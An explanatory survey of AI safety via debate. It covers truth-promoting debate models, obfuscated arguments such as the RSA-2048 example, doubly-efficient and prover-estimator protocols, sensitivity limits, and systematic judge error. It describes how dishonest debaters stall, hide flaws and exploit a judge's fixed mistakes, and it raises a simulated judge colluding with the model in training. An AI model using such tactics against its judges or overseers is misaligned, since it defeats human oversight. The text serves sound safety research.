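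The judge's only fault in this model is treating the features as if nobody had selected them. Otherwise, leaf error comes entirely from what the debaters leave out, so the model isolates the effect of the turn limit. If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on just one more, the error can reach its maximum of 1, and for some questions it averages ½.

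Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this happens. One is that some questions are *unfair*. Suppose the question is whether N + 1 particular features all equal exactly 1, and they do. The honest debater can reveal only N of them, while the liar spends every turn on irrelevant features. The judge considers it practically impossible that the last hidden feature is exactly 1, so the judge answers no.

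Other debates are *unstable*. For example, a judge might have to decide whether the number of 1s among six features, each either 0 or 1, is odd or even. All six are 1s, but the judge expects a 1 only 1% of the time. After seeing the first feature, the judge is 95% sure the total is odd. After the second, the judge is 96% sure it is even, then 97% sure it is odd, 98% sure it is even, and 99% sure it is odd. The sixth feature shows that it is even. The judge is most confident in the wrong answer just before the end, which supports Irving and colleagues' decision not to let the judge choose when to stop.

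In the third case, the liar *stalls* by revealing an unlikely problem with the true answer, which drops the judge's estimate to zero. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely solution. In a harsher version, the reply takes several turns. If each distraction takes the liar one turn to raise and the honest debater three to answer, three distractions use up nine of the honest debater's turns. A stalling liar can push a refutation past the end of the debate, just as Berliner's program used delaying moves to push the loss of its bishop past the search limit.

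In an unstable debate, speaking second gives a debater an advantage equal to the distance between the two answers, so Kovařík and Carey suggest switching the speaking order and comparing the results. If the results differ greatly, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. By this test, precommitment greatly improved the MNIST game. But a debate can pass the test and still give the wrong result, as in the unfair question above, where the judge's estimate is zero whoever speaks first.

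Some kinds of question are much safer. If each feature is independent evidence for or against a claim, the order of speaking makes no difference, and both debaters present their strongest evidence. The error then depends on how much stronger the unused evidence is on one side than on the other. If the debaters also present their evidence from strongest to weakest, the judge can sometimes stop early. A debater with three turns left, whose last point had a strength of 2, can add at most 6. If that isn't enough to change the winner, the judge can skip the remaining turns, as a search skips a pruned branch. The error can also shrink gradually as the debate gets longer, if each feature matters at most half as much as the one before and the debaters reveal features bit by bit. Kovařík and Carey's bound on the error is then 1/16 of the answer's possible range after 16 rounds, and less than 1/1,000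 after 100.

These results all take the judge's decision rule as given. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, ask which rule the judge should adopt. In their example, a politician wants to know which of two economists has more historical cases on their side, but has time to check only four from each. One has 32 cases and the other has 8, so both can supply four. The politician can still learn something by announcing a random ranking of all possible sets of four cases and favouring whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. But for debates in general, Heckett and Conitzer proved that determining whether any rule always picks the right winner is NP-complete, and so probably infeasible in large cases. The PSPACE theorem guarantees that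 a suitable judge exists for each problem, but finding a good judging rule can itself be hard.

Kovařík and Carey's bleakest results also depend on how little their debaters can say. A debater can reveal a feature but cannot make a general claim for the opponent to attack. Kovařík and Carey regard this omission as important. With such claims, the unfair question takes one step, in which Alice says that all the features equal 1 and Bob has to name one that doesn't. Deciding whether the number of 1s is odd or even works like counting primes. Alice states the answer for each half of the features, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Repeating this takes ten steps for 1,000 features, while revealing them one by one would take 1,000. But Bob has to know which half is wrong, and for many real questions finding that out may be as hard as answering the question itself.

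## Arguments too large to check, and rules that answer them, 2020–2026

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates between people to see whether the 2018 rules worked in practice. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the set-up in *Writeup*. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges who knew little physics to pick the right side more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

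In the first debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. The researchers therefore made each debater split an argument into a few short claims, and each new round dealt with a single disputed claim. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguity. In one debate, "the iceberg" included the trapped air only when that suited the speaker. The researchers responded by adding *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement at issue. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument later came under attack, so it can't adjust its answer. This is easy to arrange with language models, but human debaters could only approximate it.

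In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and that some step must be wrong, but cannot say which one.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Suppose neither debater can find those primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. If it were not, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the numbers up to the square root into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob has run a standard test that shows the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her two claims is false, but he can't tell which without knowing roughly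 where the factor lies. Choosing the right range every time would lead him to the factor after about 1,024 halvings, but he has to guess, so the debate almost certainly ends at a number that is not a factor. The judge does the division, finds that Alice is right about that number, and declares her the winner.

The verdict in this debate is wrong because Bob's search failed. The judge made no mistake and would have scored every other leaf correctly, including the one with the factor. The minimax value of the tree is also correct, because a Bob with unlimited computing power would go straight to the factor. A better judge would therefore not change the verdict. It would have changed the result of the earlier debate about counting primes, where the debaters searched perfectly but the judge thought 15 was prime.

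Barnes and colleagues give an example of the same problem in counting primes, where the debaters can count exactly only within small ranges and have to estimate for larger ones. Suppose Alice overstates the number of primes up to 2^60 by 1,000 and spreads the excess evenly whenever she divides a range. Bob's estimates aren't precise enough to show which half contains more of the error, so he picks halves at random. When they reach a range small enough to count, about a billion numbers, the chance that it contains an error is about one in a million.

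Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending any false statement F. Alice picks a statement P that neither debater can settle and that seems equally likely to be true or false. She then argues that P is true and that P implies F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which. She defends each claim the same way, using two more unsettled statements, Q and R.

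| Alice's claim | The only case in which it is false |
|---|---|
| Q implies P | P is false and Q is true |
| "Q implies P" implies P | P is false and Q is false |
| R implies "P implies F" | P is true and R is true |
| "R implies 'P implies F'" implies "P implies F" | P is true and R is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being false. Each further level doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After 20 levels there are 1,048,576 claims, and Bob has to admit that any particular one is almost certainly true.

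The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest argument trees for two of the physics questions. With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim at a leaf for the honest debater to win. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps, the chance that all 60 are right is 55%. A dishonest opponent can also claim that an honest argument must have a flaw somewhere. A judge who accepts every argument in which nobody finds a flaw will let obfuscated arguments win, but rejecting all such arguments would mean rejecting many true conclusions.

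In the RSA example, Bob might answer the argument by explaining that factors are hard to find, whereas errors in the proof behind his test would be easy to find. Barnes and Christiano therefore did not think this example would defeat debate. They saw no similar answer to the physics arguments, and they believed they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. But this was the judgement of a small team that often argued both sides. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically.

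Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can justify confidence in an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. The argument must therefore be short, or so robust that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are false.

### Writing the whole argument out

One response is to make a debater write down every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Its debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem requires, and the judge does far less. The honest debater must still win against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

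In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole calculation, the other, Bob, points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An obfuscated argument fails because Bob can go through the whole transcript in about the time Alice took to write it. If a model drafts a contract, a human rater reads a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. The debaters use their own predictions of what people would say, so people only have to answer the judge's questions.

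People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the 2023 paper also has a version for a noisy judge. In this version, the judge answers "yes" to each question with some probability, and each answer is a separate random draw.

1. At each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. The debaters draw the answer together. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the answer is yes. Separate copies of the debaters supply the numbers, so neither debater can choose a number to suit the other's.
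3. Bob may stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong.
4. If he does, the judge puts that question to people many times and compares the share of yeses with Alice's figure.

Suppose a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. Bob objects. Alice wins if close to 75% of the raters see the flaw, and otherwise Bob wins.

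This check cannot detect very small errors, which can compound. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and succeeds only if every step does. If each step has a 99.9% chance of success, the plan succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.8%, it succeeds only 14% of the time. Alice could therefore change the result by misstating every probability by a tenth of a percentage point, which the judge would hardly notice.

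Brown-Cohen and his co-authors therefore require the plan to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that for any two judges,

difference in the chance of a final yes < K × (largest difference in the chance of a yes to any single question).

K limits how much small leaf errors can grow on the way up the tree. Beal's model of game search had no such limit. In the plan with 1,000 steps, K has to be at least 230. If the plan instead picks one of 1,000 studies at random and follows the verdict on it, K is about 1. K never grows faster than the number of steps in the plan.

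The number of human answers grows with K² but not with the length of the argument, so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. Even with K = 1, settling a single challenge takes about 20 million answers under the published constants. Those constants are meant for a proof, not a practical design, and the authors' computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

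The bigger restriction is that Alice has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough patience. This gives up the original hope that debaters could explore a tiny part of an argument far too large to write down. Barnes and Christiano had already remarked that anyone able to write out the whole argument could have a model trained to imitate a human checker check every step. The theorem allows for answers that vary at random, but it leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong about some of the questions.

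### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to debates that follow only part of the argument. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to find the false one.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
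2. Alice divides the current claim into a fixed number of sub-claims, q.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. Alice chooses one sub-claim to debate next, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat this for d levels of decomposition, and a person judges the last claim.

The scoring depends on Bob's consistency. At each level, the judge compares Bob's earlier probability for the current claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for the sub-claims. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the gap and Bob loses the same amount. If they differ in the other direction, she loses. At the last level, the judge compares Bob's earlier probability with the human verdict instead.

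Suppose Alice makes an obfuscated argument with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one, which is probably true, so Bob is probably wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that sub-claim into ten more and picks again, he can give each a 99% chance and will probably be wrong by only 1 point. Alice gains very little because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Similarly, a reviewer of a tangled program can say that it probably contains a bug without being able to point to it.

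The theorem guarantees that, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob can calculate probabilities she can't reliably tell from the truth, using not much more computing power than she does. The extra computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims but about a billion for ten, so q has to be small. The theorem proves only that such a Bob exists. The proof constructs him by correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has, so in practice training would have to find him some other way.

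Bob can also use probabilities dishonestly. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on ten sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob says that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which. He can then consistently give the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 90%. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim but by only 10 about any sub-claim Alice can choose.

To limit this, the theorem requires a stable argument. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each answer to a sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε. For ten sub-claims that must all be true, ρ is 10. The stakes also rise by a factor of ρ at each level, so Alice gains more when Bob's lie is exposed than she lost before then.

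An honest Alice who has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim correctly can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she lies, a suitable Bob can keep her average score below that. This average-case guarantee covers her score over many questions, not the verdict on any one of them, and assumes that Bob adapts to Alice's strategy. It requires stability only of honest arguments. An Alice with an unstable argument loses on average whether her conclusion is true or false.

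The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability by the probability of each sub-claim given the ones before it. The July 2026 revision uses each sub-claim's overall probability instead. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the original problem, which Barnes had always seen as telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. The protocol rejects both instead of telling them apart, because its stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed with this assessment. But Barnes also thought that obfuscated arguments might be hard to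 construct for many real claims, and that the honest debaters in the physics trials could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

The theorem also requires Bob to know whatever Alice knows, as Irving explained in the same discussion. If she is the stronger model, she may understand an argument that he can't follow. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train models with the protocol. The training did not produce truthful arguments, though the models had only about a billion parameters each.

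### Limiting how sensitive an argument may be

In 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a simpler choice. He can either object that Alice's argument is too delicate or pick one of her sub-claims and continue. The full rules are as follows.

1. Everyone agrees in advance on a limit ρ, a number of levels d, and a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote.
2. Alice answers the question. At each level she divides the current claim into q sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. If her answers don't add up to the claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
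3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes in those answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, he shows this and Alice loses.
4. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves on to it.
5. After d levels, a person judges the last sub-claim. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it, and loses if not.

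Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 published papers on some question support a certain statistical method. Each sub-claim is that one paper is sound and supports the method, and she says this is true of 66 papers, or two thirds. If her main claim is false, at most 49 papers really support the method, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking one she is wrong about. The sensitivity, ρ, is the inverse of this chance, so it is about 4.

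If Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the method, a single bad paper would overturn the majority, so checking a random one of the 50 might have only a 2% chance of exposing a lie. The sensitivity is 50, which is above the limit of 4, so Bob objects and Alice loses immediately, even if her claim is true. The table shows how the sensitivity changes between these cases. In the last column, every level has the same structure.

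| Papers Alice says support the method, out of 99 | False ones needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity ρ | ρ³, for three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

With the limit at 4, Alice must claim at least 66 supporting papers. If the agreed rule required all 99 papers to support the method, the sensitivity would be 99, and picking sub-claims at random would be no better than searching the whole tree.

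The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*. A group of answers is *critical* if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each answer a nonnegative weight, making the total as small as possible while ensuring that the weights in every critical group add up to at least 1. This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob then picks each sub-claim with probability equal to its answer's weight divided by the total.

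Suppose a conclusion needs one key experiment to be sound and at least two of three supporting studies to agree, and Alice says that all four sub-claims are true. The key experiment is a critical group on its own, so it gets a weight of 1. Any two of the studies also form a critical group, so each study gets a weight of ½. The weights total 2.5, so Bob picks the experiment 40% of the time and each study 20% of the time. He therefore has a 40% chance of picking a false sub-claim if the experiment is unsound or if two of the studies disagree with the conclusion.

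The same reasoning works for any rule. If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her false answers would reverse the conclusion, so they form a critical group. Their weights add up to at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, and Bob therefore picks a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The debate then moves to another false claim, and the argument repeats. After d levels of decomposition, he has caught the lie with a probability of at least

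ρ^(−d).

In the example with 99 papers, suppose each claim about a paper rests on 99 sub-claims of the same kind, and each of those on 99 more. The tree then has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With ρ = 4, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. Running 64 debates catches it at least 63% of the time, and running 293 raises this to at least 99%. Li and colleagues give the number of runs as about ρ^d log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. For n = 10,000, this is about 590 debates, which together miss a lie less than once in 10,000 times.

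This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it holds for every question, not just on average. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does, which should make it easier to train for. But Alice still has to find a decomposition below the limit and know the right answer to every sub-claim.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if people's judgements are a *black box*, meaning that one can ask for them but not see how people reach them. They assume that an honest Bob works with the judge and that both can see the entire tree. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point and each leaf is a different question, being right at least 90% of the time takes at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 52. With fewer, there is always some set of false leaves that the questions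 would probably miss.

This limit covers both the questions Bob puts to a person and those he answers from his own predictions of human judgement. If he could check all 970,299 leaves himself, he could show the judge a false one directly. The result therefore limits what Bob and the judge can do together, but it doesn't establish how little a human judge might have to do.

A single leaf error can still decide a debate, even under the rule that keeps arguments robust. If a judge scores all 970,299 leaves and gets 1% of them wrong at random, taking the majority at each level will almost certainly keep the mistakes from changing the result. But a debate reaches only one leaf, so a mistake there decides it. At that error rate, an honest Alice would lose about 6 of the 590 debates. A lying Alice who is caught no more often than the theorem guarantees would lose about 15, so the two can still be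 told apart. With five levels instead of three, they would lose 1.0% and 1.1% of their debates. The judge's error rate at the leaves therefore has to be small compared with ρ^(−d), which falls quickly as levels are added. Having several people judge each leaf and taking the majority would help if their mistakes were independent.

Sensitivity also determines how well a judge can do without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replaced debate with spot checks on a single model, partly because they doubted that two debaters would be equally able and that one of them would be truthful. Their method works if the result stays the same when up to a small fraction ε of the human answers change. The number of answers to check then grows roughly as 1/ε. They report that earlier work had shown no single-model method can handle every calculation, because the judge would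 have to check every answer in an unstable one. According to Li and colleagues, robustness to changed answers is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight.

### How few bits a judge has to read

In the debate about a calculation made of logic gates, the judge needed to read 23 bits of the transcript for a million gates. In February 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, extended this to every problem that debaters with unlimited computing power can settle before an efficient judge. The result covers only how much the judge has to read, which grows in proportion to log n, where n is now the length of the input.

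The proof applies the same method to the judge's own work. Alice also carries out the procedure the judge would normally use to reach a verdict, and Bob disputes one step of it.

If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads fewer has too few places to look. For a million-bit input, this minimum is 20 bits, and letting the judge choose at random where to look lowers it by at most about three. The paper also gives "around 20" as the practical figure, but that figure depends on the checking procedure. If the procedure takes n² steps, the same method requires about 43 bits.

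The theorem assumes that Bob can always find the wrong step, so these small numbers do not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The theorem also sets no limit on the length of the transcript the debaters must produce. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how much a judge would have to read if the debaters had limited computing power or if some steps depended on human values.

The theorem also assumes that the judge reads every bit correctly and makes no mistake in checking the step. In the example with a million gates, 20 of the 23 bits give the number of the gate that Bob disputes. If the judge misreads one of these, the judge checks a different gate, which is probably correct, and a lying Alice wins. With a 1% chance of misreading each bit, the chance of at least one mistake is 21%. Reading every bit three times and taking the majority takes 69 readings and reduces this to under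 1%, but only if the mistakes are independent, because rereading doesn't help a judge who misreads the same bit in the same way every time.

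## Judges who are wrong in a pattern, 2018–2026

Most of the debate rules proposed between 2020 and 2026 deal with debaters who cannot find a flaw. They assume that the judge answers the last question correctly, or at least that the judge's mistakes vary between attempts. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly, as when a judge who believes that 15 is prime gives that answer every time the question is asked.

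### Errors that repetition leaves in place

*Random errors* vary between repeated judgements of the same question, while *systematic errors* recur every time the judge meets the same kind of question. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time on average. The first errs at random on each attempt, so the majority of its answers over five attempts is wrong only 0.9% of the time. The second always gets the same one in ten questions wrong, so five attempts at any of those questions produce five wrong answers.

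Many real errors are partly random and partly systematic. If 60% of people answer a question wrongly, the majority in a random group of 11 will be wrong 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 will be wrong 98% of the time. Voting selects the most common answer, so it helps only if that answer is right.

Training on verdicts has a similar effect. A debater who exploits a judge's fixed mistake wins every time and learns to return to it, as the liars in the MNIST game returned to 8s and 9s. The reward for exploiting a momentary lapse averages out, because the debater will probably lose the next debate of the same kind. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the likely sources of fixed mistakes.

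By this definition, an ordinary chess evaluator makes only systematic errors, because it always gives the same position the same score. These errors can still be independent from one position to the next, as Beal assumed, and so can a judge's errors.

### Counting the leaves

How fast fixed mistakes add up in a debate depends on the shape of the argument. The calculation here is this reference's own. A true claim rests on q sub-claims, all of them necessary. Each of these rests on q more, and so on for d levels of decomposition, which gives q^d leaves. The judge is permanently wrong about a share e of all leaves, scattered independently. At each level the opponent picks the branch, knowing where the judge's mistakes are. The honest debater therefore loses if the judge is wrong about even one leaf, which has a probability of

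1 − (1 − e)^(q^d).

The table uses three sub-claims per level. Its last column gives the leaf error that would hold the chance of losing at 3%.

| Levels of decomposition | Leaves | Chance of a wrong leaf when e = 1% | Leaf error needed to stay at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 9 | 9% | 0.33% |
| 3 | 27 | 24% | 0.11% |
| 4 | 81 | 56% | 0.037% |
| 5 | 243 | 91% | 0.012% |

When errors are rare, the chance of losing is roughly e × q^d, where e is the judge's error rate at the leaves, q is the number of sub-claims per level and d is the number of levels. An extra level therefore helps only if it cuts e by more than a factor of q. With ten sub-claims per level, the error rate would have to fall by more than 90% with each added level. In Beal's model, a 49% reduction was enough with ten moves per position. The debate condition is stricter because the opponent makes every choice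 in the tree. In a game, the players alternate, and a winning player may have a second good move if the evaluator scores the first one wrongly.

If a claim is false because of exactly one false leaf, an honest opponent leads the debate to that leaf, and the liar wins only if the judge is wrong about it. The chance of this is at most 1% at any depth, whereas true claims lose 91% of the time in a debate with five levels.

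Suppose the defender can choose between two separate arguments for every claim, each with three sub-claims. A true claim then fails only if the judge would wrongly reject both arguments, so the error on true claims falls from 1% to 0.09% after one level and to almost nothing after that. But a liar has the same choice. If each argument for a false claim contains one false sub-claim, the liar's chance of winning nearly doubles with every level and reaches about 27% after five.

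The rules could also select sub-claims at random instead of letting the opponent choose the branch. An honest debater would then encounter one of the judge's mistakes in only 1% of debates, but a liar with one false leaf among 243 would have to defend it in only 0.4%.

The assumption that an opponent knows all of the judge's mistakes is generous. An opponent who knew none of them would find a misjudged leaf only 1% of the time. Training against the same judge moves a debater from no knowledge of its mistakes towards full knowledge.

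The calculation also depends on which way the judge errs, since a true claim loses only if the judge rejects a true leaf. AI judges seem to err mostly in the other direction. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared 20 combinations of models, tasks and formats, and in 14 of them at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of a wrong answer. If only a tenth of the 1% leaf error came from rejecting true leaves, the chance of losing at five levels would fall from 91% to 22%. However, the judges in those experiments erred much more than 1% of the time. In one group of 982 debates, they endorsed a wrong answer 13.5% of the time and rejected a right one 3.4% of the time. Those verdicts were on whole debates, which are presumably harder to judge than single leaves.

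### Do the conditions that rescued chess hold?

Chess evaluators confuse wins with losses less often at greater depth. Debate should have the same advantage, because dividing a claim is meant to produce questions that a person can answer. But the judge's error rate has to fall as fast as the number of leaves grows. With three sub-claims per level, a judge who is wrong about one leaf in 100 at the first level must be wrong about no more than roughly one in 8,000 at the fifth.

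Some questions also become harder to judge once they are separated from the rest of the argument. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a debater who defines the same term differently in different sub-claims. A judge who sees only the leaves may find each one true and miss that they don't fit together. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

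Similarity between neighbouring positions did most to remove pathology in games, and a judge's errors are probably correlated too, since someone who misunderstands statistics will misjudge many claims about statistics. Suppose the 243 leaves fall into nine groups of 27, and the judge is right or wrong about each group as a whole. At the same 1% error rate, the chance that the tree contains any wrong leaf is 9%, compared with 91% if the errors are independent. If the judge is right or wrong about all 243 leaves together, the chance is 1%.

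The same clustering that lowers the average error over all claims makes the remaining errors much harder to correct and easier to exploit. An honest debater gains nothing from a second argument on the same subject, because the judge misjudges that one as well. A liar needs to find only one subject that the judge gets wrong, and can then divide claims in ways that lead to it.

Similar true values also help in chess, where a good position usually has several good moves, whereas an obfuscated argument has only one false step.

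A debate can end early in a calculation, code that anyone can run, or a quotation that the judge can look up, just as a chess search can end early in checkmate. Suppose half the sub-claims at each level end in facts of this kind and the other half divide into three again. After five levels, the judge has an average of 7.6 leaves to assess, and the chance of getting at least one wrong is at most 7.6%. That is far below 91%, but a single level would leave an average of 1.5 leaves and a chance of at most 1.5%. The number of leaves left to human judgement shrinks with depth only if more than two thirds of sub-claims end in checkable facts. An argument about a program might meet that condition, but an argument about which research project is most promising probably would not.

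### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) instead set out a way for a debate to allow for the judge's mistakes even if no one knows where they are. Irving was by then chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Irving starts with the full tree of questions, with people's answers at the leaves, which would take too much work to explore without debate. Suppose the tree would give the correct result if people made no mistakes, or only random ones. Irving then replaces the unrealistic assumption that people err only at random, if at all, with a weaker one, that they are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how likely each question is to come up.

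Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it, with one extra rule.

1. Bob specifies a set of questions on which he rejects people's answers.
2. The set may contain at most a fraction ε of the questions, weighted by how likely they are under μ.
3. If the debate reaches a question in the set, Bob may replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

If people's mistakes fit within ε, an honest Bob can put the questions they get wrong in his set and correct the answers, so a lie that relies on those mistakes fails. But a dishonest Bob can use the same allowance to falsify correct answers. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that survives errors in any ε-fraction of the answers.

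Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overwrite 100 answers. If Alice's true claim needs all 243 of its leaves to be true, she loses every time, because Bob has to change only one. If the claim needs only a majority of them, he would have to change 122, which is over his limit. The rule protects the judge from false claims, but it also makes many true ones fail.

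#### Which questions count

The guarantee depends on which questions the "1% of questions" is drawn from. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those that trained debaters ask at the leaves. People might be wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, while debaters learn to ask mostly questions from that 1%. Good performance on ordinary questions would then be weak evidence of safety.

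Developers can observe the questions debaters ask, so they always know how those questions are distributed. But they would have to assume that people are reliable on them, even though they may be very strange. That assumption is more plausible for ordinary questions, though perhaps nobody knows exactly how ordinary questions are distributed.

Even when the distribution μ is known, Bob cannot write out his set, because it might cover an astronomical number of questions. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination. The developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff. They ask Cliff whether he would reject the answer to a question, and restore him to the saved state after each reply. They also test him on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many answers. Bob may then overwrite an answer only where Cliff rejects it.

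This requires Cliff to work out in advance which answers Bob will need to reject, which Irving acknowledged could be very hard. Building Cliff up gradually during the debate might help, but different branches can lead to the same question, so the developers could not simply give each branch its own share of the allowance. Irving was also unsure what guarantee would remain if the debaters had realistic limits on their computing power.

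#### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, asked how anyone could choose ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers. Irving suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on some of the questions and measuring how often their answers differ from the usual ones. This method also requires knowing μ, which he called hard. His other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then reduce it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that allows useful progress, which may be smaller than people's real error rate.

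Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments robust enough to survive the rule. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the oracle's answers, so Bob can overwrite every one of them. The same thing happens in the earlier example if there are 100,000 possible questions instead of 10,000. Bob's allowance rises to 1,000 answers, and he can change all 243 leaves. Alice is then safe only if her evidence is spread over a substantial part of everything people might be asked. Irving's reply addressed the choice of ε but not this example, and the objection seems serious for any specialised subject.

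Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single fraction was too crude to describe human error. Tired or hurried people make mostly random mistakes, whereas manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. A model of the judge could account for such differences, but ε does not.

### Good human input in the 2025 safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl and her co-authors at UK AISI sketch one for a model that does AI research inside the company that developed it. Their argument needs a good debate protocol, assurance that the debaters aren't holding back winning strategies during training, and what the institute calls good human input, which means that the judges reliably reward correct answers on the questions that reach them in debates.

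The sketch also compares debate with a search of the full tree, with a simulated human judge at every leaf. Irving similarly divides the safety of debate into whether the full search would give a safe answer, even with small disturbances, and whether training debaters produces that answer. Obfuscated arguments make it harder for training to do so. Systematic human error can make the full search itself give an unsafe answer, which better-trained debaters would then only reproduce more faithfully.

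UK AISI expects random errors to average out during training, so the sketch requires limits only on systematic error: one on how far people's judgements depart from reality, and another on how far the simulated judge departs from people. The simulated judge could deliberately misrepresent people's judgements, perhaps by colluding with the model in training. The institute suggests testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception.

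Trial debates are the proposed evidence about people's own errors. In mathematics, researchers can compare verdicts with known answers, though success there may not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, they can check for known biases but may miss unknown ones. The sketch also leaves open how much systematic error is acceptable. The calculation with 243 leaves suggests that no single percentage will work, because the acceptable rate depends on how many leaves an opponent can reach.

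UK AISI considers systematic judge error one of the hardest parts of the safety case. It narrows the problem by restricting the model to technical questions and excluding value judgements, where it expects people to be more biased. It also suggests choosing the number and type of judges carefully, giving them better tools, and letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge.

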